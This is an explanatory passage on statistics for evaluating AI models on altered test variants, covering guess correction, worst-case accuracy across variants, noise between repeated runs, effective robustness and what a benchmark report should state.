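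Allowing for shared sources can change a study's conclusion. GSM-Symbolic, a study of text-only models, made 50 variants of each of 100 school maths problems and reported that accuracy fell consistently. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that lets each problem have its own difficulty. Accuracy changed significantly for only eight of them. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after allowing for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. The other models may still have been affected, because 100 problems are too few to detect a small drop reliably.

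Small tests need different formulas. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals like the one above are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommends a Bayesian method for paired results. For example, if a model gets every item right in a test of 20 pairs, the standard error is zero, which suggests certainty. But a model that loses 14% of items would still lose none in 20 about 5% of the time.

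### Correcting for guesses

Suppose that the invented test was multiple choice with four options. If a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75,

which turns 90% into about 87% and 50% into about 33%. The drop grows from 40 points to 53, because luck had hidden more of the failures on the variants. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this correction to compare questions with different numbers of options.

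The formula assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the options, but variants that target a memorised pattern are designed to violate this assumption. A model that always picks the usual answer gets every variant wrong, so its corrected score is (0 − 0.25)/0.75 = −33%, which can't be read as the share of answers it knows. On altered counting pictures, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave the correct answer 15.1% of the time, the usual answer 84.5% and any other answer 0.4%. Random guessing among four options would have averaged 25% correct.

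*FactoryBench* (2026), a test on industrial machines, keeps negative scores instead of raising them to zero, because they show that something is biasing the model towards a wrong answer.

A better estimate of luck is how often models choose a wrong option that is not the canonical answer. In CounterCount, two of the four options were of this kind, and Alzahrani and colleagues' models chose them for 11.4% of the altered pictures, or 5.7% each. Random guesses should fall equally on all four options, so they can explain only about 5.7 points of the models' 49.5% accuracy. Subtracting those points leaves about 44%, whereas the standard formula gives 33%. Luck may account for even less, because some of the 11.4% were probably miscounts.

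Evaluators can also measure the floor by removing the picture. Saxena and colleagues divide the drop by the accuracy that a model gains from having the picture at all. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the most damaging change on each of two benchmarks gives

| Benchmark | With picture | Without picture | Largest drop | Share of the picture's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 90.2% | 42.0% | 30.2 points | 63% |
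| MMMU-Pro | 35.2% | 23.8% | 9.0 points | 79% |

The drop on MMBench is more than three times as large as on MMMU-Pro, but the model lost a greater share of the benefit of seeing the picture on MMMU-Pro. The MMMU-Pro share is less certain because its denominator is a gain of only 11.4 points, measured on 532 questions.

### Getting every variant right

A model that has learned a rule should apply it whichever numbers appear in the question. *DynaMath* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) bases a score on this. It uses 501 programs, each of which generates versions of one visual maths question with different numbers, shapes or graphs, and tests models on ten versions of each question. Average-case accuracy is the share of all 5,010 versions that a model gets right. Worst-case accuracy is the share of the 501 questions for which it gets all ten versions right.

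Azmi, Hanif and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-Rho*, used the same two scores on newer models, with 606 science and maths questions. The last column below shows what worst-case accuracy would be if a model had the same chance of success on every version, independently:

| Test | Model | Average | Worst case | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DynaMath* | GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 1% |
| *DynaMath* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 1% |
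| *Sci-Rho*, maths | GPT-5.4 | 90.3% | 72.4% | 36% |
| *Sci-Rho*, maths | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2% | 66.3% | 23% |
| *Sci-Rho*, maths | Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.5% | 25.6% | 1% |

If a model always got each question right or always got it wrong, its worst-case score would equal its average score. All five models fall between the two extremes, so they have reliable methods for some questions but not others, as on Mondorf and colleagues' puzzles.

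Worst-case accuracy gives almost no credit for lucky guesses. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives the chance of guessing all *N* independent questions correctly, with *k* options each, as *k*^(−*N*), which is about one in a thousand for five questions with four options. This doesn't apply to variants that share the same answer, because a model that guesses once and sticks to its guess has a one-in-four chance of getting them all right.

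The score also penalises small slips heavily. A model that makes a random mistake on 2% of versions gets all ten versions right only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), even if it has learned every rule. Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as the evaluator adds versions, so a score over ten versions is not comparable with one over fifty.

Zou and colleagues therefore asked four models the same questions five times, with the randomness setting (temperature) at zero. GPT-4o repeated its first answer 94.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B 98.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness doesn't explain the low worst-case scores. The argument is weak for GPT-4o, because the chance that it repeats its first answer on all ten versions of a question is only 54% (0.941¹⁰). It is stronger for Qwen, where the equivalent figure is 90% but worst-case accuracy was only about half the average. The most direct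 evidence is that, for 21.8% of the questions, GPT-4o could solve some versions but failed others on every repeat.

Only some of these failures come from memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 2π as the period of a wave even when the graph showed a different period, but repeated answers of this kind made up 4.1% of its 171 wrong answers. Its most common error was misreading the figure.

### Variation between repeated runs

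Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model fully repeatable. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared two temperature-zero runs that should have been identical, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question. Running each item several times and averaging the scores is safer.

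A single run can't separate the two kinds of inconsistency. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless changes to text prompts accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's results, but it used a single run and so treats this figure as an upper limit. If an evaluator runs three variants of an item five times each, scores of 5, 5 and 0 suggest that the model consistently fails the third variant, while scores of 3, 4 and 3 suggest that it is unreliable on all three.

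Noise differs between models. *DecoyCount* (2026) ran every model three times on a counting test before comparing any results. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. The pooled standard deviation across all models was 0.70, so the study treats differences below about 1.9 points as noise. The same calculation for Kimi K3 in its noisiest condition gives a threshold of 6.8 points, though an estimate from three runs is rough.

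### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Suppose that one model falls from 80% to 75% when the test changes, and another from 90% to 76%. The second model does better on the changed test but loses more. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use this example to argue that researchers should first work out how well a model *ought* to do on the changed test, given its ordinary accuracy. They define

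effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − accuracy expected from the ordinary score.

The expected score comes from a line fitted through many ordinary models. Taori and colleagues used 78 image classifiers and fitted the line to the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong one. Suppose, for illustration, that changing the test always divides the odds by four:

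| Original accuracy | Original odds | Expected odds | Expected accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 | 69% | 21 points |
| 95% | 19 | 4.75 | 83% | 12 points |

The drop shrinks from 30 points to 12 although all three models are on the same line and have an effective robustness of zero. A developer could correctly report that a new model's drop had more than halved, but the improvement would be no more than its higher ordinary accuracy predicts. The model in the invented test, which scored 90% and 50%, is 19 points below the line, so it depends on the original conditions more than its ordinary accuracy suggests.

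Real classifiers often follow such lines closely. On a new version of the ImageNet test, accuracy on the original test predicted the new score almost perfectly, and most methods meant to make models robust didn't lift them above the line. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, though it didn't always help. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021; a different Miller) found strong correlations on several other kinds of image, but weaker ones for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images.

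A positive score can be misleading. Classifiers trained to resist deliberate tampering were 6.7 points above the line on slightly different frames from the same video. But on these frames, comparable models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same kind of model without it. They were above the line only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen further. A model trained on the published variants will also score above the line without having learned the skill.

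The line may also bend. Taori and colleagues included a set of photographs chosen because one particular classifier got them wrong. Weaker classifiers scored close to chance on these, and accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. Tests that leave out the items certain models got right, such as Asadi and colleagues' cleaned benchmarks, probably have a similar bend, and a model just past the bend would look unusually robust.

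There may be too few comparable models to fit a line for the leading VLMs. An alternative is to compare models with nearly equal ordinary accuracy. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for pairs within one percentage point of each other. The model whose reasoning steps matched the images more faithfully lost 4–7% less on unfamiliar data. The study covered only eight models, so the result is promising but not firm.

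Neither approach works when the original items are too easy. All five leading models in Vo and colleagues' study scored 100% on the ordinary pictures, so those scores can't show which model counts better. Suppose a developer improves a model's counting accuracy from 60% to 90% without changing how often it recalls the usual answer. Its score on the originals stays at 100% and its score on the variants rises, so the drop shrinks and the model seems to rely less on memory. The invented logos from the matched control would show that the model's counting had improved, because its score on them would rise too.

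### What a report of the test should state

*AusClinBench* (2026), a text-only test of Australian clinical policy, reports its results carefully. It gives an interval for every score, runs exact McNemar tests on all 378 pairs of models, and corrects for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, the models in about 19 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally good. The paper also states that its intervals leave out variation between runs.

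One of its rules excludes any item that no model answers correctly, on the grounds that the item is probably unclear. This would be harmful in a test for memorisation, because if every model gets an item wrong by using the same shortcut, the rule would remove the best evidence of that shortcut. People's answers are a better way to find unclear items.

A report on a test with variants should state:

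- the skill and its range, the suspected pattern, and the answer that the pattern predicts for each variant
- for each model, how many items it got right in both versions, only the original, only the variant, and neither
- the number of source items and of variants per source, with an interval that allows for shared sources
- the model version, reasoning effort, tools and number of runs, and how much the scores varied between runs
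- the number of answer options, the score without pictures, and how many wrong answers were the predicted one
- the scores of people and models on the matched controls
- the number of refusals and unreadable answers, and every excluded item with the reason.
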